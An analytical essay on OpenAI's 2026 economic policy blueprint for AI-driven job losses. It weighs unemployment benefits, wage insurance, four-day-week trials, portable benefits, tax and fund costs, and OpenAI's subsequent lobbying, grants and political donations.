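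In the Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets*, Raderman adds that unemployment insurance should replace a larger share of lost pay, and that the government should fund many kinds of training because nobody knows which jobs will grow. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives an example of how a targeted program could go wrong. Ten years ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, but demand for radiologists has since grown, so a subsidy for them would have gone to people who didn't need it.

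Helping everyone who loses a job costs more than helping only workers displaced by AI. American employers lay off roughly 20 million people a year even in good times, and many of them soon find other work. An extra $1,000 for each would cost $20 billion a year even if AI displaced nobody. But a program only for workers displaced by AI would be unfair, since it might pay a laid-off lawyer more generously than a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt. The best compromise is probably to tie the trigger to total unemployment, pay the same basic benefits to everyone who is out of work, and reserve special help, such as long retraining, for occupations that are clearly shrinking.

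### The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has already tried helping only people who lost jobs for one particular reason. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which President Kennedy created in 1962, offered income support, training and moving costs to workers who lost their jobs because of imports. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), officials rejected all 26 applications they received for more than six years afterward, partly because the law required workers to show that imports from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss.

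Congress relaxed the test in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. Then the Reagan administration tightened it again, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. Congress let the program lapse in 2022, so it no longer accepts new workers.

Its biggest test came in the early 2000s, when a surge in Chinese imports eliminated up to 2 million American jobs, by economists' estimates. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Many who qualified waited months or even years after their layoff for help. An AI program that required proof that AI caused the layoff would probably be slower still, because customs records imports, but there is no comparable record of AI replacing workers.

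The evidence on the program's results is more favorable than its reputation suggests. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica estimated that the program cost society a net $53,802 per participant, mainly because people earned less while they trained. But the study followed workers for only four years, during and after a deep recession, and participants may have differed from the people who didn't join.

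The economist Benjamin Hyman produced stronger evidence than Mathematica's in a 2018 paper. He made use of the fact that some government investigators approved far more applications than others, so whether a worker got help depended partly on which investigator handled the case. Hyman found that workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income during the course but earned $50,000 more over ten years. They were also more likely to change industries and move to places with better jobs. The gains faded in states that offered only short training. Workers displaced by AI face an added difficulty, because software may be able to do the new job before they finish the course.

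### Wage insurance

The trade program also paid workers aged 50 or over half of the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above that age with otherwise similar people just below it. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% over the first two years, and raised earnings by $18,000 over four years. Eligible workers returned to work sooner, so they paid more tax and drew less in unemployment benefits. The researchers conclude that the program brought in more money than it cost.

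That makes wage insurance the most promising item in OpenAI's package, but the evidence comes from older workers who had lost jobs to trade. Anthropic (2026), which also proposes it in an economic policy framework published that June, notes that studies from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The American program's limits also suited factory workers better than office workers. It paid half of lost wages, up to a total of $10,000, and nothing to anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. A claims handler who went from an $80,000 job to a $50,000 one would receive $15,000 a year and so reach the limit after eight months.

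Congress could raise the limits on wage insurance, but it helps only people who find another job. If AI leaves too few jobs for everyone who wants one, paying people to accept lower wages may mostly change who gets hired rather than how many people do, and it could let employers offer less. Wage insurance works best early in the transition, when other work is still plentiful.

### What happened in 2020 and 2021

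In March 2020 Congress expanded unemployment benefits faster and further than ever before. It added $600 a week to everyone's benefits until July, and later $300 a week. It also paid for extra weeks and created a temporary benefit for people the normal program excludes, such as freelancers and gig workers.

Lawmakers considered replacing a fixed percentage of each person's wages, but they chose a flat $600 because many states' computer systems were too old to do the calculation. As a result, most recipients got more from unemployment benefits than they had earned at work. Even so, research that Anthropic cites finds that the expanded benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. But employers were hiring again within months in 2020, so these findings may not apply if benefits last for years.

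Delivery was much worse. States took months to set up the new programs while the federal government kept revising its instructions, according to the National Employment Law Project's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026). Criminals took at least $100 billion, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center report summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Post-Pandemic Reforms to Unemployment Insurance*. That is about a ninth of the roughly $900 billion that states and the federal government paid in unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

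Senator Ron Wyden wants to bring back the pandemic benefit for people outside the normal unemployment system. *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears*, from the conservative think tank AEI, says his plan would invite fraud. The objection has force because the pandemic benefit at first let applicants certify their own eligibility. But the normal program excludes young people looking for a first job, the group that AI may have hurt most so far, because they have no earlier wages on which to base a claim.

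An automatic trigger could prevent some of these failures. If states knew years ahead what they would have to pay and to whom, they could program and test their systems before the claims arrived. The trigger would not fix old computers, so OpenAI is right to put repairs to existing programs first. Those repairs are the least glamorous part of the plan and the easiest for Congress to postpone.

### What a year of support would cost

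Replacing half of the test case's $1.2 trillion in lost wages for a year would cost $600 billion. If the losses fell on 16 million people who had each earned $75,000, each person would get $37,500. If they all kept looking for work, unemployment would rise to nearly 14%, from the 4.3% that Fortune (2026) reported for March.

Existing unemployment insurance would pay $208 billion of the $600 billion if all 16 million people qualified and received $500 a week for 26 weeks. The expanded safety net would have to supply the other $392 billion.

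Little of the money from the blueprint's other measures would arrive in time, even if Congress had passed them beforehand.

| Source | Revenue in the first year |
|---|---|
| Corporate tax rate of 28%, on existing profits | $115 billion |
| The same increase on new AI profits, if half are taxable | $45 billion |
| 3% tax on AI revenue | $11 billion |
| Higher tax on capital gains, with an end to stepped-up basis | $11 billion |
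| 5% payout from a fund holding 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $7 billion |
| **Total** | **$189 billion** |

The new taxes would raise less than a third of the $600 billion, and all of it would be needed to replace lost revenue. In the test case, the Treasury loses $212 billion when half of the new profit escapes tax. Even with the new taxes, the budget would be $23 billion short before paying for any extra benefits. A tax on "sustained" AI returns would probably come later still, because the returns have to last before they count as sustained.

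The government would therefore have to borrow nearly all the money in the first year. The extra benefits and the remaining loss of revenue would push the deficit from about $2 trillion to around $2.6 trillion, if states borrowed from Washington to pay their part. Borrowing is a sensible way to pay for a bad year, and spending by people on benefits would keep others in work. At 4.5%, interest on the extra $600 billion would cost $27 billion a year.

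Borrowing is a poor way to pay for a permanent change, since the government would have to borrow another $600 billion the next year. Congress could save in advance, but it would have to raise taxes now for a wave of unemployment that may never come. Even if it set aside the whole $115 billion a year from existing profits, building a $600 billion reserve would take more than five years.

### Plans from Marinescu and Anthropic

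Nobody can know at the start of a wave of layoffs whether it will last one year or 20. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) therefore proposes two programs. AI Adjustment Insurance would give people displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. The Digital Dividend would give everyone a small cash payment funded by a tax on the digital sector, which the government could raise if jobs became permanently scarce.

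Marinescu's plan is attractive because the payment system for a lasting crisis would already exist and work. The dividend would also reach first-time job seekers, and officials wouldn't need to ask why anyone was out of work. But the insurance half has the same weakness as Trade Adjustment Assistance, because workers would qualify only if AI had displaced them. Marinescu could fix this by opening it to all displaced workers, at a higher cost. The dividend would start at only about $32 a year for each American if the government paid it from the $11 billion that a 3% tax on AI revenue would raise in the test case.

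Anthropic's framework is much more specific than the blueprint about when each measure should begin. It relies mainly on the total unemployment rate, which is widely understood and doesn't require proof that AI caused the unemployment.

| Unemployment | What Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with people changing jobs more often | Investment accounts for more Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for keeping workers, easier entry to licensed occupations |
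| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the hardest-hit industries, monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Income support for years, with new taxes and possibly a basic income or a national fund |

The gap between the first two levels is wide. Unemployment has reached 10% in only three periods since the Second World War. In the Great Recession, it reached that level in October 2009, almost two years after the downturn began, so a government that waited for 10% would have acted later than Congress did. Anthropic presents the levels as scenarios, not exact triggers, and separately suggests making Extended Benefits start automatically on the same terms in every state. That reform would probably help more people in the early months than anything else in its framework.

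At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives for companies to replace workers more slowly, as long as they apply to every company. None of OpenAI's economic measures does this directly, although an automated-labor tax might have a similar effect.

The two companies differ most on what happens if the jobs don't return. OpenAI's extra benefits end when conditions settle. Anthropic warns that some of its own early measures could do harm in a lasting slump by tying income more closely to employment, and it expects to drop them. It would also move everyone gradually toward the same benefit. If the government replaced half of former pay, an engineer who had earned $150,000 would get $75,000 a year and a clerk who had earned $30,000 would get $15,000. That gap may be fair for six months, because the engineer has a larger mortgage to pay while looking for work, but it would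 be hard to justify after both had been out of work for five years.

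## Shorter working weeks, portable benefits and support for care work

Unemployment benefits and wage insurance start after someone loses a job. OpenAI also wants companies to share AI's gains with the people they still employ, and wants more paid work in fields such as childcare and nursing. Employers would decide whether to share the gains, so the results would depend largely on whether they have a reason to do it.

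### The efficiency dividend

Workers could receive the efficiency dividend, their share of an employer's AI savings, as time off or as benefits. Employers and unions would test a 32-hour week at full pay for a limited period, without reducing output or service levels. If the test worked, workers would keep the shorter week, get "bankable paid time off", or both, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. The Decoder reports that companies whose operating costs fall would pay more toward pensions, health care and childcare.

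Doing 40 hours of work in 32 takes 25% more output per hour. A support agent who handles 200 calls a week, for example, would have to go from 5 an hour to 6.25. In a study of about 5,000 support agents in 2020 and 2021, an early AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%, which is enough to shorten a 40-hour week to just under 35. Today's tools are much better, so 25% is plausible in some jobs.

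Suppose the support company with 200 agents gets the full 25% and has no extra calls to answer. Leaving aside the cost of the AI, it has these choices:

| Choice | Agents | Hours a week | Company saves per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut staff | 160 | 40 | $2.15 million |
| Split the gain | 178 | 36 | $1.18 million |
| Shorten the week | 200 | 32 | $0 |

The bottom row shows OpenAI's trial. The employer would get the same output for the same wage bill but would still have to pay for the AI. The government would prefer that row to the top one, since cutting 40 jobs costs Social Security and Medicare $306,000 a year in payroll tax.

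### What the trials found

The largest study, *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2025), covers 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six English-speaking countries. Each organization spent about eight weeks cutting wasted time, such as needless meetings, then ran a four-day week at full pay for six months. The researchers surveyed staff before and after, and did the same at 12 companies that kept their usual hours.

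In trials of a four-day week, burnout among employees fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a five-point scale, while it barely changed among the 285 employees in the comparison group, according to Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?*. Job satisfaction and mental and physical health also improved, largely because people slept better, felt less tired and thought they were working more effectively. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that well-being was still high a year after the start and that more than 90% of the companies kept the shorter week.

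These results are good news for workers, but they don't settle OpenAI's question of whether output holds up, because the researchers didn't analyze company-wide productivity. Most companies kept the policy, which suggests that output didn't collapse, though a company may also keep a popular policy that slightly reduces output.

The companies in the trial had volunteered, so they probably expected a shorter week to suit them. Dolan (2025), in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*, reports that the comparison companies had considered the trial but not gone ahead, so they may have been different from the start. Employees also rated their own well-being, and those who want to keep the shorter week have a reason to give positive answers. Fan and her colleagues say their estimates are probably too high and ask for randomized trials.

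The participants' average working week fell from 39 hours to just over 34, according to The Fiji Times' *'How we think about the future'*. That average suggests that few of them got down to 32 hours. To keep output the same, they would need to produce about 14% more per hour, compared with 25% for a cut from 40 hours to 32.

Other trials did measure output, but less carefully. Microsoft's Japanese office reported a 40% rise in productivity, measured as sales per employee in a single month of 2019. *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) cites this figure as evidence for the shorter week. South Cambridgeshire District Council in England tried a four-day week for 27 months with more than 700 staff and adopted it permanently in July 2025. The 4 Day Week Foundation, which campaigns for the policy, reports faster planning decisions, faster housing repairs and savings of £399,263 a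 year, or about £570 per employee. The council is a useful case because it has to answer the public's calls and can't drop its least profitable customers. But the trial had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

All of this evidence comes from trials that didn't depend on AI, and the two companies in the 2026 examples didn't set out to measure what AI contributed. *The 32-Hour Workweek (With Full-Time Pay)* (Diekmann, 2026) reports that OCCU, a credit union in Oregon, has moved to 32 hours at full-time pay. The chief executive of Safeguard Global, a staffing company, dropped its four-day mandate after some employees worked longer hours from Monday to Thursday to get Friday off and others worked on Fridays in secret, according to Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026). Safeguard's experience shows how a trial can pass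 OpenAI's test for the wrong reason. If people hide their extra hours, output holds up and the company concludes that 32 hours are enough.

### Why a company would share

Some companies would gain from a shorter week because fewer employees would quit. If 60 of the support company's 200 agents quit each year and replacing each one costs $10,000, halving departures would save $300,000. That is about a seventh of the $2.15 million the company could save by cutting staff.

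A second reason is that AI may not work as well as employers expect. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI, and that it expects half of those layoffs to be reversed, often offshore or at lower pay. A company that shortened the week instead could lengthen it again without finding and training new people. Workers also have little reason to tell their manager about a faster way to do the job if doing so is likely to get them laid off. A promise to share the time saved would make them more willing to speak up.

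Competition discourages companies from shortening the working week. If a rival gets the same 25% productivity gain and keeps its staff on 40 hours, its labor cost per call falls by a fifth and it can charge less. Schawbel, who has researched the four-day week for seven years and favors it, expects companies to fill any time AI frees with more work. He notes that in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week, but the American average has fallen only from 38 hours in 1950 to 34 today.

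Unions have overcome this problem by winning shorter hours across a whole industry at once. After a seven-week strike in 1984, German metalworkers won a series of cuts that brought their week down to 35 hours by 1995. The economist Jennifer Hunt found that hourly pay in industries that cut hours rose enough to keep workers' pay roughly level, but that the shorter week created no extra jobs. American workers are in a weaker position, since only about 6% of those in the private sector belong to a union. AI could weaken their position further. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, a paper by Siddarth and Zaremba for OpenAI's foundation, warns that workers may lose bargaining power if labor's share of income falls. The blueprint's "worker voice" proposal would give employees a say in decisions but no power to refuse them.

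A subsidy could make up for some of that weakness. More than half the states already run work-sharing programs, which pay part of an unemployment benefit to people whose employer cuts their hours instead of laying them off. An agent on $50,000 who went to 32 hours would lose $192 a week in pay and, if the full benefit were $500, get $100 back. If Congress let employers top up the rest, keeping an agent on full pay would cost the company $92 a week for the hours not worked, instead of $192. These programs are meant for temporary slumps, so they would suit a trial but not a permanent change.

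A law would be the strongest tool for shortening the working week. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano called for a 32-hour week with no cut in weekly pay or benefits, and tied it to AI's productivity gains (Sataua, 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring*). Their bill would phase the change in and could alter when overtime pay begins (Hill, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders Reintroduces 32-Hour Work Week Bill*). If overtime at one and a half times the normal rate started after 32 hours, an agent who now earns $962 for a 40-hour week would earn that amount for 32 hours and $1,322 for 40, a 37.5% increase that few employers would pay for long.

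But the law would apply whether or not AI had made a company more productive. A restaurant that gained nothing from AI would face a 25% rise in hourly labor costs, and the support company would have one more reason to replace its agents altogether. The law would also leave out many office workers, because salaried professionals often have no right to overtime. Federal rules usually exempt insurance claims adjusters, for instance.

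This is the best argument for OpenAI's voluntary trials. AI's effect on output differs greatly between jobs, and policymakers in Washington don't know which companies can manage a 32-hour week. A trial lets each company find out, requires it to maintain its service to customers, and is easy to abandon. Trials can also give lawmakers better evidence than they have now, particularly if the government funds them on condition that it randomly chooses which applicants start first. A European project led by the University of Salford will at least study experiments that failed, according to Seminal's *Could a four-day week work for everyone?*. But voluntary trials can't change the minds of employers that would rather have the $2.15 million.

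### Benefits in place of time

Larger employer contributions are easier to arrange than a shorter week, because a company can choose how much of its savings to share. An extra $1,000 a year in a retirement account would grow to about $66,000 in 30 years at a 5% return.

OpenAI overlooks that the efficiency dividend could add to the erosion of the tax base that the company warns about. Employers' payments into retirement plans and health insurance are exempt from payroll tax, so a $1,000 raise brings Social Security and Medicare $153, while a $1,000 pension contribution brings them nothing. If employers across the country gave workers 1% of total wages, about $120 billion, as benefits instead of raises, the two programs would collect roughly $17 billion less a year.

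### Benefits that follow the worker

Workers who lose a job can also lose any benefits that came with it. Family health insurance through work cost about $27,000 on average in 2025, of which employers paid about $20,000. A claims handler who loses the job can usually keep the plan for 18 months by paying the whole premium plus a small fee, or about $2,300 a month, which is more than unemployment benefits of $500 a week would cover. Retirement savings are easier to keep, though under some plans a worker who leaves within three years loses the employer's contributions.

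Under OpenAI's proposal, several employers could pay into "standardized accounts attached to the individual, not the job" (quoted in Nicastro, 2026, *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*). Nicastro, writing for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, rejects most of the blueprint but welcomes this part, because people who fear losing their insurance stay in jobs they would otherwise leave. Making it easier to change jobs would help if AI shrank some occupations while others grew.

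The difficulty with portable benefits is deciding who pays for them. Employers contribute nearly $8,000 a year to a single full-time worker's health insurance and often nothing for part-timers. If someone worked 10 hours a week for each of four companies, each might owe a quarter of that, or about $2,000, which would add almost $4 an hour to the cost of employing them. Voluntary contributions tend to be much smaller. In a Pennsylvania pilot, the delivery company DoorDash paid 4% of couriers' pre-tip earnings into their benefit accounts, or $400 on earnings of $10,000. Unions object that such accounts let companies avoid hiring couriers as employees, which would give them more rights.

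With portable benefits, the claims handler would still own the account after the layoff, but the $20,000 a year would stop unless the government replaced it. OpenAI is funding the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, to work on a design for portable benefits that covers health, retirement, leave and training. The design would include "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when a whole occupation changes, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). None of the 14 projects in that round of grants is a trial of a shorter week or of a route into care work.

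### Care work and the family benefit

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*, OpenAI suggests that people whose jobs disappear could work in the "care and connection economy", which ranges from childcare to community services. OpenAI expects AI to take over some of the paperwork in these fields, but expects people to still want care from humans.

Care jobs are available, but many pay little. In 2024 the typical home health or personal care aide earned about $35,000 a year and the typical childcare worker about $32,000. A claims handler on $80,000 who moved into either job would lose more than half their income. Nurses earn far more, but training takes years. Care work can also be physically hard, with night and weekend shifts, and some people are not suited to it. Some men avoid it because they see it as women's work, though that may matter less here than it did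 for factory workers, since women already hold most clerical and customer service jobs.

Care workers' pay is low largely because of how care is funded. Medicaid is the biggest source of money for long-term care, so state and federal budgets limit what aides earn. Parents pay for most childcare and can't afford much more. Raising the pay of the country's 4.3 million home health and personal care aides from $35,000 to $50,000 would cost about $65 billion a year, and much of it would fall on Medicaid, which Congress cut in 2025. If training vouchers helped displaced workers move into care without new public money for wages, those workers would compete for the same budget and might push wages down.

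A shorter week is also hardest to provide in these jobs. A care home that needs two aides on duty at all times has to fill 336 hours a week. That takes 8.4 full-time aides on a 40-hour week and 10.5 on a 32-hour week, and faster paperwork won't reduce the number needed. Iceland's trials included hospitals and schools but cut the week only from 40 hours to 35 or 36, according to *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of the research.

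The family benefit would support people who already care for relatives without pay. They could receive it while working part-time, studying or starting a business. OpenAI gives no amount. Germany's long-term care insurance pays families between €347 and €990 a month, depending on how much help the relative needs. In the United States, about 63 million people look after an adult or child with an illness or disability. Paying each of them $500 a month would cost $378 billion a year, twice what the blueprint's new taxes and fund would raise in the first year of the test case. A benefit only for people who provide many hours of care would cost much less, but officials would have to check the hours. A generous payment could also draw some carers, mostly women, out of jobs they would struggle to get back.

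### Who gains and who is left out

The efficiency dividend would mostly go to hard-to-replace workers at profitable employers. Dolan reports that most participants in Fan's study were graduates, and many worked in professional services and nonprofits. A cashier who works 25 hours a week gains nothing from a 32-hour limit unless hourly pay also rises. A company that outsources its call center may keep the savings rather than share them with the agents.

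Portable benefits would do more for part-timers, freelancers and people between jobs, if someone pays into the accounts. Of these measures, only the family benefit would reach people who can't take a job because they are caring for someone.

Graduates looking for a first job would get the least, because they have no employer to share savings with them and no account to carry over from a previous job. A shorter week could help them if companies hired more people to cover the missing hours, but in OpenAI's trials the existing staff have to produce as much as before, so companies would not need extra staff.

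## What OpenAI and the government have done about the proposals

OpenAI can lobby for its proposals, pay for research on them and offer its own shares, but it can't raise taxes or extend unemployment benefits itself. Its conduct since April gives some idea of which proposals it will work for.

### The case against OpenAI

OpenAI spent little on the blueprint compared with its revenue. The only money it promised was for research, and it later awarded grants totaling $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $2 million in revenue about every 40 minutes.

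The timing also looks convenient for OpenAI, which Salvaggio notes was under pressure from its planned stock market listing. Forecasting that AI will soon do enough of the country's work to upend the tax system makes a company that sells AI look good. Higher taxes on profits would hurt its shareholders. Raising the corporate rate from 21% to 28%, for example, would take another $700 million of every $10 billion in taxable profit. But OpenAI's proposal names no rate and has little chance of passing, so it doesn't frighten investors, and the company could publish the forecast without much risk of paying the tax.

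The most serious criticism comes from Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", Goldman reports. He argues that a national fund and a new tax system are politically difficult and won't happen on their own. The worry is that OpenAI will point lawmakers toward distant reforms while resisting rules they could pass now, leaving them with neither. Leicht would rather the AI industry used its political money and lobbying skill to support the reforms.

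Salvaggio's example of such resistance is OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. The bill called for outside audits of the most powerful models, incident reports and a public computing cluster, all of which resemble ideas in the blueprint. OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to the details, or to a state making these rules, rather than to the goals. The bill did not cover taxes or a wealth fund, so OpenAI's opposition is better evidence of how it treats regulation than of whether it wants to be taxed.

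Soribel Feliz, who advised the US Senate on AI in 2023 and 2024, complained to Goldman that senators had already heard most of these ideas in nine policy forums during those years. She said the hard part was building ways to carry them out.

### The case for taking the paper seriously

Companies rarely suggest taxes on their own industry, and OpenAI said it was itself likely to gain from the wealth it wants to share. Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, accepts that readers should suspect self-interest but finds the paper more comprehensive than anything elected politicians have produced. He wants politicians to turn it into policies that serve everyone. A company's motives matter less when it suggests a tax than when it makes a promise, because Congress would write the law and the tax would raise the same money whoever suggested it.

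The Searchlight Institute wants lawmakers to hold OpenAI to what it wrote in the blueprint, starting with public investment in the power grid, which Searchlight also supports. A senator could do the same with taxes by quoting the blueprint to any OpenAI lobbyist who opposed a higher corporate rate. But the lobbyist could easily reply that OpenAI wrote only that policymakers "could" rely more on taxing capital.

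Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate it, told Goldman that the blueprint was a real improvement on the company's vaguer earlier papers. He particularly praised its suggestions on audits and incident reporting, which are in the safety half.

OpenAI has since done more on the blueprint's safety proposals than on its economic ones. In May 2026 it endorsed two bills, the federal Kids Online Safety Act and Illinois SB 315, which requires independent audits of large AI developers. They were the first bills it had endorsed in its policy newsletter, according to OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility*. "Regulatory nihilism" is therefore too harsh a description of its position on safety.

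### What survived in the June agenda

On June 3, 2026, two months after the blueprint, OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda setting out what it was asking governments to do. Most of the blueprint's economic ideas that the agenda includes appear in one sentence, where OpenAI says it will work with policymakers on a more ambitious plan that "contemplates portable benefits, tax modernization, public wealth funds, and adaptive safety nets".

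| April blueprint | June agenda |
|---|---|
| Higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income and sustained AI returns | Not named; only "tax modernization" |
| Automated-labor tax | Not named |
| Retention credit | Not named |
| Public Wealth Fund | Named, without details |
| Adaptive safety nets | Named, without details |
| Portable benefits | Named, without details |
| Efficiency dividends and 32-hour week | Missing |
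| Family benefit | Missing |
| Pathways into care work | Help moving into "human-centered work" |
| Worker voice | Work with unions on AI training, but no formal say in decisions |
| Help for "AI-first entrepreneurs" | AI tools and training for small businesses |
| "Right to AI" | Affordable access to useful AI |

The ideas that kept some detail are mostly ones that would bring OpenAI more customers, such as training programs and cheaper access to AI. The tax proposals lost the most detail. "Modernization" could equally mean a higher capital gains tax or a tax cut.

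OpenAI says the agenda isn't a complete list, so it may not have abandoned the ideas left out. It named no bill on taxes, benefits or a fund. It was far more specific about safety, where it named three state laws and bills it supports and asked Congress to require a federal agency to test the most capable models.

In the agenda's section on data centers, OpenAI also favors "industry-neutral and predictable tax and incentive frameworks". That description would cover a higher corporate rate for every company but not a special tax on data centers. If OpenAI applied the same principle to profits, the blueprint's "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" would not fit it either.

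OpenAI has promoted the fund more than the taxes. On the day it published the agenda, Altman went to Washington to see White House officials, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Bernie Sanders. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026) lists finding a way to pass AI's financial windfall on to consumers as one of his aims. The 5% stake he later discussed with the administration would be a real cost to OpenAI's owners if it went ahead, which weakens the charge that the company has offered nothing.

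OpenAI campaigned separately on computing power. A week before Altman's visit, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the four party leaders in Congress to argue that "strategic compute" was a matter of national security.

### The grants and the Washington workshop

OpenAI kept its promise to pay for outside research. By June 9 it had received more than 400 responses to the blueprint and had closed the inbox. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) required grant applicants to name the proposal they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge", so critics could apply. On August 17 OpenAI announced 14 winners. About half are working on the blueprint's proposed taxes, funds or benefits, and the others study subjects such as hospital software, biological risks and parliamentary oversight.

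The choice of winners reflects well on OpenAI. The Tax Foundation, which opposes higher taxes on investment, will study how AI could change the sources of public revenue and compare ways to respond. The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute will jointly work out which signs of disruption should trigger which policies, a question the blueprint left open. The European Centre for International Political Economy will compare social wealth funds with employee ownership and other ways to spread capital.

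The Tax Foundation will judge each tax by its simplicity, stability and efficiency, among other criteria. OpenAI's summary doesn't list who would bear the tax among them, which is odd because OpenAI raises concerns about concentrated wealth in the blueprint. The final paper may still cover it.

*NTU team's AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI* (Koh, 2026) reports that four researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will receive a $100,000 grant, half of it in credits, to build a tool that predicts how households would respond to cash handouts. The researchers start with anonymized spending records from more than a million users of a South Korean budgeting app and group similar people into profiles. AI agents then act as those households and decide what to spend or save. The team will check the agents' choices against what South Koreans did when their government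 gave out money in July and September 2025.

A tool like this could estimate how much of a Public Wealth Fund payment people would spend. But the South Korean money had to be spent by a deadline and only at certain shops, so people had an unusually strong reason to spend it. A model that correctly predicts their spending could still be wrong about a yearly check that people can save.

None of the 14 projects has reported results. They run for six months, and OpenAI expects to publish findings in 2027.

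The Washington workshop is harder to count as a follow-up to the blueprint. OpenAI announced it in July 2025, nine months before the blueprint, as a policy hub and a showroom for its products. In Semafor's *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals*, Lehane called the company's technology its "best advocate" and its best lobbyist. The workshop opened in May 2026 with AI training for high school students, older adults and veterans. OpenAI also held public talks in the city on jobs, computing infrastructure and journalism. The in-person events it listed for October covered cybersecurity, biodefense, teenagers and sport. These events may be useful, but AI training does little to settle who should pay for a national fund.

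### Political money

OpenAI says it has given nothing to candidates, campaigns or super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says the company also has no employee-funded committee. Lehane told CNN that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending. OpenAI still lobbies in its own name.

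OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. He and his wife, Anna, have given it at least $25 million, which is 25 times the cash in OpenAI's research grants. OpenAI says the donations are personal and that it neither directs the network nor sees how it operates. But Goldman reports that Lehane is considered a force behind the network's efforts. The money is legally separate from the company's, but voters can reasonably take it as a sign of what OpenAI's leaders want.

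Altman gave $1 million to Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, and that March he reportedly hosted a fundraiser for Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. A year later, Warner proposed ending the immediate tax deduction for data centers, but the fundraiser isn't evidence of Altman's view of that plan.

Leading the Future doesn't campaign on taxes. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) describes the group's dispute with a rival network, Public First, as mainly about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Anthropic has given Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million, which can be used only for public education on AI policy.

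Leading the Future backs people in both parties, but its early winners included three Republicans running for the House: Jessica Steinmann, Chris Gober and Laurie Buckhout. It spent a total of $1.75 million on them, based on figures in *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (Axios, 2026). On April 6, the day the blueprint came out, the network pledged another $1.5 million for three more Republican primary candidates, according to *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* (Pack and Steinhauser, 2026). These candidates might not all vote with their party on a capital gains tax, but Republicans in Congress have opposed such increases for decades, so helping to elect more of them probably makes the blueprint's taxes less likely.

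Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a Democrat who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in a House primary, which he lost. Calvin saw a contradiction, since OpenAI was by then proposing similar safety rules. The network told CNBC that it supports the law as signed and that it had opposed Bores largely because he wanted a stricter version.

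The AI super PACs achieved less than their donors hoped. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, and that most of the Republicans they backed in close contests lost in November. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from election filings that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

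### Measures in Congress and the White House

Members of Congress have proposed their own versions of several ideas in the blueprint. The label next to each version gives its supporters' party.

| Measure | Closest idea in the blueprint | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Government takes 50% of AI companies' shares | Public Wealth Fund | Sanders (independent) |
| Tax on AI tokens or revenue | Automated-labor tax | Casar (Democrat) |
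| Tax on data centers' electricity | Taxes on AI companies | Salinas (Democrat) |
| No immediate deduction for data centers | Higher taxes on corporate income | Warner and Wyden (Democrats) |
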